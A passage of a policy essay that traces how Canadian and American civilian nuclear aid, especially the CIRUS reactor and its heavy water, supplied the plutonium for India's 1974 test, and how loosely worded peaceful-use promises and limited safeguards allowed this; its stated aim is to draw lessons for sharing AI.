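# Civilian nuclear assistance that fed weapons programs, and what it implies for sharing AI

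## The assumption that peaceful and military nuclear uses could be kept apart

Civilian nuclear assistance is the state-authorised transfer of nuclear technology, material or know-how to another country for declared peaceful purposes. From the mid-1950s the United States, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and other suppliers sent reactors and fuel abroad and trained foreign scientists to use them. India, Pakistan and Iraq drew on such help in their weapons programs. India used plutonium from a reactor covered by loosely worded promises, Pakistan relied on trained people and leaked industrial knowledge, and Iraq hid secret work at inspected sites.

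The suppliers relied on a separability assumption, the belief that they could share a technology's benefits without also giving the recipient its dangerous capability. Governments and companies considering whether to share advanced AI now face the question of whether such a separation is possible. In the nuclear case, physics is the first reason it is difficult.

### Two bomb materials

A nuclear explosive needs material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. The two materials used so far are plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain the reaction.

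Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium, which is almost all uranium-238. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, over many stages. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. Bombs need uranium enriched much further, but the process is the same. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose the plant loses none of the 7. To reach 5 per cent, it must remove about 860 of the 993 other atoms. To reach 20 per cent it must remove about 965, and to reach 90 per cent about 992. The count does not measure machine time or electricity, but it shows why a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done much of the separation needed for bomb material.

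Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium while it runs, whether or not the operator intends it. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a chemical plant can extract the plutonium from used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Reprocessing also has a civilian purpose, since the recovered plutonium can fuel reactors.

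A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium, because heavy water, which is made with the hydrogen isotope deuterium, slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A country with such a reactor and a reprocessing plant can obtain plutonium without enriching uranium. Canada supplied India with a reactor of this type, the CIRUS research reactor.

### How much material matters

In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a "significant quantity" of each nuclear material for inspectors to work to, and estimates how long a country would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

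| Material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The times are for a country that has already built and tested every plant it needs and has the non-nuclear parts of the bomb ready. The 25 kg is the mass of the uranium-235 alone, so at 20 per cent enrichment it corresponds to 125 kg of uranium.

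A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing, and it is not a critical mass (the least that will sustain a chain reaction). The agency uses the figure for planning, scheduling inspections so that nobody can remove that much between two visits without detection. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argued that people are mistaken when they read it, as they often do, as one bomb's worth or the minimum that a bomb requires. For plutonium the IAEA's figure is 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg. Moore reckoned that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure, which an agency short of money could hardly afford. The threshold for a timely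 warning therefore depends partly on the budget. He also pointed out that if less than 8 kg is enough for a weapon, the system has a gap.

### The warning of 1946

American officials knew that peaceful and military nuclear uses overlapped before any of these exports began. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to study controls on atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

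The consultants concluded that promises backed by inspection would not give security if each nation ran its own dangerous plants. They gave the example of a power reactor under a treaty that allows its use for heat but forbids bombs. The reactor makes plutonium either way, so inspectors have to establish what the owner does with the plutonium, and rival nations have good reason to suspect that it is going into bombs. The consultants cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They doubted that able people would want the job, and thought that inspectors who only policed would soon fall behind the technology.

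The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Because countries could not legally run such facilities themselves, others would not have to prove misuse. They could treat a country's opening a mine or starting work on such a reactor as sufficient warning.

Nations would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were the clearest case, followed by small research reactors. "More marginal" were power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel. Denaturing uranium or plutonium means mixing in another isotope of the same element that spoils the material as an explosive but leaves it usable as fuel. Chemical methods cannot remove the added isotope, so a country that cheated would need an isotope-separation plant. Barnard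 and colleagues guessed that a country which seized the fuel of one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. They also admitted that the fuel had to come from dangerous reactors, which would generate about as much power in total as the safe ones.

Public discussion soon exaggerated what the consultants had claimed for denaturing. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publication, the Department of State released a statement by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had been among the five consultants. The scientists expected denaturing to be useful within the wider plan but not sufficient on its own. They thought it would probably take one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they warned that it would be unwise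 to count on even one year unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed. With some materials, they added, denaturing would only make the weapon less effective.

Part of the idea survives in today's rules, which treat uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent as a lesser danger because it is diluted with enough uranium-238. The rules make almost no such allowance for plutonium, which the IAEA classes as directly usable in explosives unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238. Plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel contains far less of that isotope.

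### Atoms for Peace

The Atomic Development Authority was never created. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower (1953) asked the nuclear powers to contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a bank under a new international agency, which would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for "power-starved areas". The 1946 plan would have kept dangerous material and plants in international hands, whereas Eisenhower's would have distributed fissile material to the people who wanted to use it.

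Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the scheme could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of worldwide inspection. He did not expect secrecy to last, and told the Assembly that the knowledge several nations had would eventually reach others, possibly all others. This is the best argument for what followed, because a supplier who expects the knowledge to spread anyway loses less by sharing it and can at least attach conditions. But Eisenhower also spoke of handing the weapon to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace". In that picture the military part is a wrapper around something peaceful, whereas Barnard and colleagues had described a single industry with two uses.

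Congress provided the legal basis on 30 August 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act, *Public Law 703* (1954). The act provided for commercial licences and included a chapter on international activities, where section 123 covered cooperation with other nations. A later version of section 123, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), forbids cooperation until the President has received a proposed agreement that includes, among other things, the partner's guaranty on safeguards.

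The IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957, when its statute took effect, and held its first General Conference in Vienna that October, according to its anniversary article *Ten Years Old*. The statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. A country that receives help through the agency pledges not to use it for any military purpose and accepts safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection designed to detect diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors may go to all relevant places at all times. Plutonium and other by-products must stay in peaceful use, and the agency may require the country to deposit any excess with it.

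The IAEA's safeguards powers apply only to its own projects and to arrangements where the parties ask for its safeguards, so two governments could still trade a reactor on whatever terms they liked. Safeguards also vary in scope. Comprehensive safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not. Facility-specific safeguards, which the IAEA calls item-specific, cover only named plants or supplied items and leave the rest of the program uninspected. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* recorded that India, Israel and Pakistan were still under facility-specific safeguards that year.

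Suppliers also had their own interests. Eisenhower said in his speech that he wanted to shrink the weapons stockpiles, open a new channel for talks, and let all peoples see that the great powers put "human aspirations first". Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* adds that he hoped to free money for domestic programs and to develop tools against the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of this concerns influence and prestige, at a time when newly independent countries were choosing allies. He hardly mentioned markets, but the commercial motive is easier to see in the 1954 Act, which provided for both commercial licences and foreign cooperation. The young reactor industry had good reason to want customers abroad. It is difficult to judge how much each motive weighed, because the founding documents are mostly about need. Any of these motives could lead a supplier to accept a vague promise,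 or to hesitate before accusing a customer of breaking one.

### Four conditions for keeping the uses apart

For the separability assumption to hold in practice, four things have to be true.

1. The supplied item cannot easily serve weapons. Medical tracers pass. A reactor that makes plutonium, or an enrichment plant, does not.
2. The promise is clear. Supplier and recipient must agree on what counts as peaceful, and on whether the pledge covers the item alone or also whatever the recipient makes with it.
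3. Someone sees a breach in time. Barnard and colleagues wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to act. With separated plutonium metal, on the IAEA's estimates, that may leave little more than a week.
4. Someone acts on it. Under the statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the country to put things right and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for supplied materials and equipment back. Anything stronger depends on governments.

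When the first condition holds completely, the other three scarcely matter, because there is little to promise or detect. When it fails, the other three must all hold, since a clear pledge is of no use unless others can detect a breach and will respond to it. Reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants all fail the first condition, so most nuclear supply has depended on the other three. India, Pakistan and Iraq each tested those three conditions.

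### Diversion and indirect help

Diversion means using supplied items, or material made with them, for weapons in violation of the terms of supply. A country that received civilian help and later built a bomb did not necessarily divert that help. To prove diversion, one has to identify the item, the forbidden use and the term of supply it breached. The IAEA reserves "diversion" for nuclear material and speaks of "misuse" when, for example, a country puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor and removes it after some of it has turned into plutonium.

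Civilian help can also advance a weapons program without any diversion. A chemist who learned reprocessing in a foreign laboratory may later work on bombs. Industrial contacts can yield drawings and the names of suppliers. An open research centre gives a government a respectable reason to hire physicists and import equipment, some of which may end up at a site that inspectors never visit. The recipient may do all this without breaking any term of supply, and its accounts of nuclear material may balance exactly. The IAEA statute lists information among the things that safeguards should keep from military use, but its remedy for a breach is the return of materials and equipment, and a scientist's knowledge can't be returned.

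Stricter terms and more frequent inspection can deter or expose diversion, but they do much less to limit the risk from trained people and industrial contacts. A supplier's main chance to limit that risk comes before the transfer, when it chooses whom to teach and what to show them.

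## How the CIRUS reactor produced plutonium for India's 1974 test

The plutonium in the device that India exploded on 18 May 1974 came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied as development aid. R. K. Sinha, director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, confirmed this when the reactor closed in 2010, Deccan Herald reported. The United States sold India the reactor's heavy water, and an American firm sold it designs for the plant that separated the plutonium. India provided much of the uranium, built the separation plant and made the device.

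### The reactor, its heavy water and its fuel

In the summer of 1954, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's Department of Atomic Energy, asked the British for help with a heavy-water reactor of about 5 megawatts, but they were not eager (Sarkar, 2022, *Ploughshares and Swords*). Atomic Energy of Canada Limited was eager, because it wanted a foothold in the Indian market and had a design that already worked. Talks began late in 1954, the two governments signed in April 1956, and Canadian General Electric took on the construction. The money came through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. CCNR (1996), a Canadian group critical of nuclear exports, put the cost at about $17 million, of which the Canadian government paid $9.5 million.

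Canada modelled CIRUS on NRX, a 40-megawatt reactor that had run at Chalk River, Ontario, since 1947. According to CCNR, Canada had built NRX to make plutonium for American weapons, and engineers knew well that heavy-water reactors were good at making it. As president of the UN's 1955 conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, Bhabha told delegates that nuclear power would give many nations fissile material, from which "the making of atomic bombs is but a relatively small step".

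The 40 megawatts are heat, not electricity. CIRUS first sustained a chain reaction on 10 July 1960 and reached full power in 1963.

CIRUS could not have started without heavy water, and Canada had committed most of its own supply elsewhere. The historian Robert Anderson found in *Slow Release* that the Canadians turned quietly to the United States, which supplied almost 20 tonnes. The minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission support his finding. The commission approved the sale of 11 short tons for "an NRX-type reactor", on top of 10 tons it had approved earlier, at $28 a pound, for a total of 19 tonnes and a little under $1.2 million. (Sarkar assigns the American sales of 1955 and 1956 to a smaller Indian reactor, ZERLINA, but ZERLINA was not of the NRX type.) The reactor had been called the Canada-India Reactor, or CIR, and "US" was added because the United States supplied the heavy water.

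The uranium came partly from Canada and partly from India. *India diverted fuel from a Canadian research reactor* (2019), an anonymous post that draws on George Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb, puts Canada's share at half of the initial load. Sinha described the fuel only as indigenous, which is consistent with the post if India made the later loads itself. A supplier of reactor fuel can attach conditions to each delivery or stop the next one. Canada lost that leverage once India could fuel CIRUS from its own mines.

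### Why the fuel came out early

Plutonium-239 starts to build up as soon as the reactor runs. Some of it splits, and some absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. *Applications of Fission* (2024) traces both isotopes to the same neutron capture in uranium-238. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240.

Weapon designers want little plutonium-240 because it splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the device has fully compressed its core. This causes a "fizzle", an explosion much weaker than the designer intended. Rajaraman (2008) adds in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* that plutonium from long-irradiated fuel is hotter and more radioactive, though a weapon maker can still use it with extra care and some loss of yield. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239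 and less than 7 per cent plutonium-240. Rajaraman explained in a lecture that an operator has to remove the fuel rods early to get it, which is a poor use of the fuel for producing energy.

Engineers measure how much fuel has been used by its burn-up, the heat released per tonne, in megawatt-days per tonne. Rajaraman puts the burn-up of CIRUS fuel at about 1,000, compared with about 6,700 for Canadian-type heavy-water power reactors. CIRUS therefore used nearly seven times as much uranium to produce the same heat.

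On 14 May 1964 Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote to the Secretary of State about a report that India was changing the reactor's core every six months. In *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, Hughes (1964) considered six months quite short for normal research but the best interval for producing weapons-grade plutonium. He concluded that the Indian government had already made a "first deliberate decision" on the way to a weapon, and that it wanted such plutonium, or at least the ability to produce it, available on demand and free of safeguards. But he was relying on one intelligence report about the fuel. He also wrote that his bureau had no evidence of a weapons research program and would expect to see some if one existed, as The Hindu noted when the memorandum became public.

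India had a civilian reason to want plutonium. Its long-term plan called for breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and make more of it. This explains the separation plant better than the six-month cycle, because breeders do not need weapons-grade material. Rajaraman notes that the prototype breeder India later designed was to start on 1,910 kg of ordinary reactor-grade plutonium. A government that wanted only breeder fuel would have had good reason to leave the uranium in longer and get more plutonium from each tonne. Removing the uranium early is evidence that India wanted to keep a weapon possible, but it does not show that India had decided to build one.

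### A year's output

The amount of plutonium in the fuel depends mainly on how much heat the reactor has produced. To release one megawatt-day of heat, a reactor must split about 1.05 grams of uranium-235. Each atom that splits gives off two or three neutrons. One keeps the chain reaction going, and uranium-238 absorbs many of the rest. At low burn-up in a heavy-water reactor, this leaves about five atoms of plutonium for every six atoms that split, or roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which is the figure Rajaraman uses for CIRUS.

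A 40-megawatt reactor running continuously at full power would produce 40 × 365 = 14,600 megawatt-days in a year. Actual output is lower because operators have to stop the reactor for refuelling and repairs. At 60 per cent of full output, it would produce 8,760 megawatt-days, which at 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day yields about 7.9 kg.

| Share of full output | Megawatt-days a year | Plutonium a year | Fuel used a year at low burn-up |
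|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7,300 | 6.6 kg | 7.3 tonnes |
| 60 per cent | 8,760 | 7.9 kg | 8.8 tonnes |
| 70 per cent | 10,220 | 9.2 kg | 10.2 tonnes |
| 80 per cent | 11,680 | 10.5 kg | 11.7 tonnes |
| 100 per cent | 14,600 | 13.1 kg | 14.6 tonnes |

The most commonly published range, 6.6 to 10.5 kg a year, corresponds to 50 and 80 per cent in the table. It comes from the same calculation as the 7.9 kg figure, with different assumptions about how often the reactor ran, so it is not independent support for that figure. Rajaraman assumed 70 per cent from 1963 to 1991 and estimated about 9 kg a year, but warned that the true figure would be lower if CIRUS had long periods of poor operation unknown to outsiders.

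Only the Indian government could settle the matter, and it keeps the operating records secret. Ramana (2022), in *The Inaccessible Archive*, describes decades of trying to work around this. The reactor's published power sets an upper limit on how much plutonium it could have made, but for a better estimate he needed to know how often CIRUS had stopped and for how long. In 2007 he and a colleague asked two Indian nuclear bodies for cost figures, including the cost of transporting used fuel from a breeder reactor then under construction. Both refused, citing a legal exemption that covers national security, and the appeals failed. He does not expect the CIRUS logs to be easier to get.

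At a 60 per cent capacity factor, CIRUS would have made almost exactly 8 kg of plutonium a year, which is one IAEA significant quantity.

### The separation plant at Trombay

Plutonium in used fuel can't be used in a bomb until it is separated from the uranium and intensely radioactive fission products that make up most of the fuel. At a burn-up of 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, each tonne of fuel holds about 0.9 kg of plutonium. India built a reprocessing plant in the same complex as CIRUS to extract the plutonium.

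India separated the plutonium using PUREX, an American process in which workers dissolve the fuel in acid, then use an organic solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium from the fission products and afterwards from each other. The Kellex Corporation, which had helped build reprocessing plants for the Manhattan Project, was later renamed Vitro and won the contract for a new PUREX plant at Hanford, the US plutonium site in Washington State. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let such firms sell what they had learned. Sarkar records that Bhabha signed a contract for PUREX designs with the company's foreign subsidiary, Vitro International, in 1959. They were introduced by Edward Durell Stone, the architect of the US embassy in New Delhi, who later designed the Trombay plant's façade.

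Indian engineers built the reprocessing plant and adapted the designs to local conditions. It opened in 1964, a date that India's nuclear regulator, AERB, confirms, and could treat 30 tonnes of fuel a year, twice what CIRUS could use at full power. DiaNuke's *Reprocessing Spent N-Fuel*, an article hostile to the Indian program, says that engineers designed and opened the plant in haste and that it then suffered contamination and breakdowns.

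No foreign inspector had a right to enter the reprocessing plant, because safeguards at the time applied only to the items supplied. India's agreement with Canada covered CIRUS, but Canada had not supplied the plant. India had built it from drawings bought from Vitro, so it counted as Indian. Sarkar found that the sale was legitimate and uncontroversial, at a time when people did not yet see reprocessing as a proliferation danger. The IAEA's safeguards system was not in place when Canada and India settled their terms, and the agency later had no power to inspect a plant that India chose not to submit.

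Inspectors could still have reached the plutonium if the controls had followed it from CIRUS into the neighboring plant that received it. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, calls the safeguards in the Canadian agreement minimal and finds that they left India wide scope to use the spent fuel. Bhabha had fought broader controls in the negotiations on the IAEA's statute, complaining that safeguards on each new use of fissionable material would produce "an infinite chain of control".

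Sources disagree about how much of the plant was India's own work. At its inauguration, Bhabha credited the design and construction "entirely" to India's own scientists and engineers, which leaves out Vitro. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005), Paul Leventhal, who had investigated the matter as a US Senate staff member in the 1970s, attributed the plant to a secret consortium of American and European companies but named none of them. Sarkar's account is better supported because it identifies the firm, the contract and the year, though it doesn't rule out that India also bought equipment abroad.

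### From the stockpile to the device

India is known to have used the first plutonium from Trombay in the 1974 device and in PURNIMA, a small plutonium-fuelled test reactor completed in 1972. In its official history, the Department of Atomic Energy presents PURNIMA as the logical next step towards breeder reactors. The reactor's full name, Plutonium Reactor for Neutronic Investigations in Multiplying Assemblies, also describes measurements that a bomb designer needs, of how neutrons multiply in a mass of plutonium.

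According to figures published in the late 1970s, PURNIMA contained 21.8 kg of plutonium and the device up to 8 kg. The total, just under 30 kg, is less than four years of CIRUS's output at 60 per cent. The device alone used about one year's output.

The timing works too, but the margin is smaller than the annual figures suggest. The Trombay plant stopped for decontamination and repairs in 1972. Used fuel has to cool before reprocessing, and if it cooled for three years, as Rajaraman assumes for later decades, only fuel that left the reactor before 1969 was ready in time. CIRUS would have made about 47 kg of plutonium from the start of 1963 to the end of 1968, and the plant would have had to recover a little under two-thirds of it to supply both PURNIMA and the device. India probably had more to spare. It was already reprocessing in 1964, a year after CIRUS reached full power, so the first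 fuel cannot have cooled for three years. A test reactor like PURNIMA also runs at such low power that its fuel hardly changes, so India could have removed some of that fuel for the device.

The plutonium needed for a first bomb was also easy to hide because the amount was small. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent to the US ambassador to India on the day of the test, cited a 1972 opinion of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board. The board thought that enough plutonium for a first device could easily go missing and be recorded as scrap or processing losses.

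The device was an implosion design, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. About sixty scientists and engineers worked on it, according to Anderson, and they exploded it underground in the Rajasthan desert. India did not release the technical results for years. The official yield is usually given as about 12 kilotons of TNT, but many outside estimates are lower. A weapon would have used the same plutonium, but Subramanian (2022), an Indian defence analyst, writes that the device was not configured to serve as a weapon and that India probably meant only to show that it could make one.

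A lack of plutonium did not delay India's test. In October 1964, just after China's first nuclear test, Bhabha announced that India could make a bomb within eighteen months. By the calculation above, CIRUS had already produced more than enough plutonium for one, although the reprocessing plant had only begun to separate it. Anderson dates the decision to test to 1971–72.

### The quarrel over the heavy water

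Washington at first treated the explosion as Canada's embarrassment. Leventhal, then a Senate staff member, recalled that an Atomic Energy Commission official telephoned him in May 1974 to assure him that the United States had "absolutely nothing to do with it" and that the plutonium had come from a Canadian reactor. Yet Schneider had already noted in a cable of 18 May that the United States agreed in 1956 to provide heavy water for CIRUS, and that India had promised to use the water for peaceful purposes. If that heavy water was still in the reactor when the plutonium formed, the United States had its own grievance against India and some responsibility for the explosion.

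US officials disagreed about whether to ask India if it had used American heavy water to make the device's plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (August 1974) called the American supply "widely known", since the Canadians had taken pains to mention it in public. A director in the commission's international security division wrote the paper, and he wanted the government to ask because he thought silence would weaken every other agreement of the kind. Anderson's archival work indicates that the State Department preferred silence. Its officials did not want questions from Congress, and they had trouble finding firm evidence of the sale until they came across it in a cupboard in the Delhi embassy.

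According to Leventhal, the Senate Government Operations Committee confronted the State Department in 1976 about the American heavy water at CIRUS. The department replied that the water had leaked away at 10 per cent a year and was gone after ten years, before India produced the plutonium. The committee then learned from Canada that the loss was less than 1 per cent a year. Leventhal recalled both rates 29 years later, and he had been on one side of the argument. The exchange itself is certain enough, since an index kept by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists a State Department response of June 1976 to Senator Abraham Ribicoff on the subject.

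The State Department's conclusion does not follow even from its own figure. A reactor needs a nearly constant amount of heavy water, so the operators replace what leaks. The old and new water mix, and each later leak carries off some of both. After ten years of losing 10 per cent a year, the American share would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, which is between 6 and 7 tonnes. It would reach zero only if all the water that leaked were American. At 1 per cent a year, the American share would still be 90 per cent, about 17 tonnes.

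The plutonium formed well before the test, so ten years is also the wrong interval. If the leaks began in 1960, American water would still have made up more than half the total until early 1967, even at the higher rate. By the end of 1966, CIRUS at 60 per cent would have made about 32 kg of plutonium, four times what the device needed. No public record identifies the fuel rods that supplied the device, but it is hard to see how the American water could have played no part.

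India could have replaced the heavy water lost from CIRUS with its own. The Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* reports that India bought its first heavy-water plant, from Germany, in 1962. That plant, at Nangal, later made 10 to 12 tonnes a year, according to a press report it cites. At that rate, the plant could have replaced a 10 per cent leak in about two months. This would support a claim that some of the water in CIRUS was Indian. Leventhal rejected that argument because he thought the original promise "contaminated" the whole reactor, so replacing part of the water did not free India from part of the promise.

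The US government never ruled on whether CIRUS had violated the 1956 contract. Decades later, when the Bush administration wanted a new nuclear agreement with India, the State Department told a Senate panel that it could not determine whether there had been a violation, according to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*.

### What India would have lacked

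India had capable physicists, its own uranium and a government willing to pay. In 1956 Indian engineers completed a 1-megawatt reactor, APSARA, using British drawings and imported enriched fuel. They then built the reprocessing plant. No foreign supplier is known to have helped with the explosive device itself.

Without foreign supply, India would have had no reactor in 1960 that could make plutonium in quantity, and no heavy water to run one. Many of its engineers would also have missed their training at Chalk River. Dhruva, the 100-megawatt reactor that India built itself at Trombay, did not reach full power until 1988. The 25-year gap between CIRUS and Dhruva is a poor measure of the time Canada's help saved, because India was in less of a hurry once it had CIRUS, and the people who built Dhruva had learned on CIRUS. If Canada had refused, Bhabha might also have gone to another seller,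 since several were competing for India's business. It seems safe to conclude that the aid brought India's plutonium forward by years, but how many years is much less certain.

The first condition for keeping peaceful and military uses apart is that the supplied item cannot easily be used for weapons. For a research reactor, this depends heavily on its power. At 60 per cent of full output, APSARA would have made less than 0.2 kg of plutonium a year, so India would have needed more than forty years to collect 8 kg. The 5-megawatt heavy-water reactor that Bhabha wanted from Britain would have taken about eight years, while CIRUS took one. The operators changed the fuel early and sent it to the plant next door, without having to rebuild the reactor, conceal anything inside it or run it in a way that its designers had not foreseen.

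## How India's peaceful-use promises were worded and interpreted

CIRUS could make bomb material without alteration, so Canada and the United States depended on India's promise to each of them to use the reactor and its plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier secured a definition of "peaceful purposes", and by 1970 both openly disagreed with India about whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful.

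### What India signed

In its 1956 agreement with Canada, India promised to use the CIRUS reactor and its products, including plutonium, only for peaceful purposes. According to a US intelligence estimate of August 1972, this written promise was the only safeguard on CIRUS, and there was no provision for regular Canadian inspections. *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a State Department briefing, attaches the estimate, a legal analysis and the key clause of the American heavy-water contract.

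Under that contract, only the Indian government could use the heavy water, only in India, and only "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The clause doesn't mention plutonium. American officials nevertheless held that India had committed itself to peaceful use of the plutonium made in CIRUS, and of any later plutonium made with that plutonium. Their argument is reasonable, because heavy water in a reactor only serves to keep the reaction going, and whoever makes plutonium with it is using it for whatever the plutonium is for. But the Americans had to argue the point, whereas Canada could cite its text. (Sisco's papers date the contract to 16 March 1956 in one place and 16 March 1960 in another. Schneider also gave 1956, which is probably right.)

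Canada obtained a little more when it supplied fuel. On 6 February 1960 its High Commissioner in New Delhi set out terms in a letter to Prime Minister Nehru. Both governments wanted to keep the letter quiet, so Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat in Washington, let an American official read it but not keep a copy. The official recorded the terms in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium made from them, only for peaceful purposes. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would write the report together.

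The audit was to cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel. The letter's drafters admitted that this was impossible, because CIRUS would hold Indian and Canadian fuel elements together and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which. As a substitute, India could offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price, but it was not required to.

India later accepted stricter terms for two nuclear power stations, one at Tarapur with American reactors and one in Rajasthan with a Canadian reactor.

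| Supply | What India had to keep peaceful | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| CIRUS reactor, Canada, 1956 | The reactor and its products | None required |
| CIRUS fuel, Canada, 1960 | Canadian material and plutonium made from it | Indian self-inspection; joint audit if Canada asked |
| CIRUS heavy water, United States, 1956 | The heavy water and, on the American reading, the plutonium | None |
| Tarapur, United States, 1963 | Fuel, equipment and plutonium, including later generations | American, then IAEA under an agreement of January 1971 |
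| Rajasthan, Canada, 1963, with some American heavy water | Plutonium made while the American water was in use, including later generations | Safeguards under an agreement between Canada, India and the IAEA |

India guaranteed that it would use the fuel and equipment for Tarapur "solely for peaceful purposes" and not for any "military purpose". Even this wording left room for dispute, since a nuclear explosion to dig a canal is not obviously military.

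### Why Canada settled for self-inspection

The American who read the 1960 letter told Williamson he thought the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson replied, off the record, that he completely disagreed with the terms. He said Lorne Gray of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited had negotiated the arrangement with Bhabha before Canada's foreign ministry knew about it. Bhabha had even wanted to keep it from his own government, but Ottawa insisted on an exchange between governments.

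Williamson called again three days later with a defence. The 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards, he said, so Canada could not impose them in a supplement. If Canada had held out, India would have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their prestige. Canada no longer controlled the project, so this fear gave India leverage.

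The American was not persuaded. He replied that when his own government found it had left safeguards out of an agreement, it tried to put them into the next contract. He also worried about the precedent. Bhabha had already hinted that similar wording might suit the United States. The American feared that if other countries learned of the letter, they would relax their own terms for natural-uranium reactors, and American manufacturers would then press Washington to relax its terms for enriched-uranium reactors. He doubted that Washington could resist the pressure. At the same time, Canada was arguing for strong IAEA safeguards.

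### Bhabha's case against safeguards

Bhabha's phrase "an infinite chain of control" describes a pledge that covers both the supplied material and everything made from it. If a supplier sent uranium once, the recipient could start a breeder reactor with the plutonium made from it. If each cycle then returned 1.2 kg of plutonium for every kilogram used, 10 kg would grow to about 25 kg in five cycles, and the original pledge would still cover all of it. Given India's plans for breeders, a few imported fuel loads could in time bring much of its nuclear industry under foreign inspection.

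He also objected that the controls were unequal. At the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute, he argued that safeguards would apply to countries that needed help but not to those able to build everything themselves. He added that a technically advanced country could take the agency's help, obey every rule, and use what it had learned in a parallel program that inspectors never saw. He meant this as a reason to doubt the value of safeguards, but it also describes fairly well what India did with the American drawings for its reprocessing plant.

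Bhabha was right that the system was unequal, since the three countries that had nuclear weapons in 1956 accepted no inspection of their own military plants. His objection to tracking material through successive generations is weaker, because plutonium that a breeder makes from earlier plutonium can also be used in a bomb. A supplier who stops tracking after one generation leaves the recipient free to make weapons from everything produced later.

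Sarkar sees such arguments as part of a wider policy. She argues that India's nuclear leaders wanted freedom of action and deliberately kept it unclear which of their technologies were for civilian use and which were for weapons. The ambiguity helped them resist foreign controls and deflect criticism at home.

### The competition for Tarapur

In the early 1960s several countries competed to build India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur. A supplier that insisted on safeguards risked losing the order to one that did not, so Canada tried to persuade France to require them too. According to a British diplomatic telegram that an online archive lists as *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), the Canadian embassy left a memorandum at the French foreign ministry. It stated that Canada would require adequate bilateral safeguards if Canadian firms bid for Indian power stations, and that Britain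 and the United States intended to do the same. In it, Canada urged all potential suppliers to apply such safeguards. France nevertheless offered reactors for Tarapur without them.

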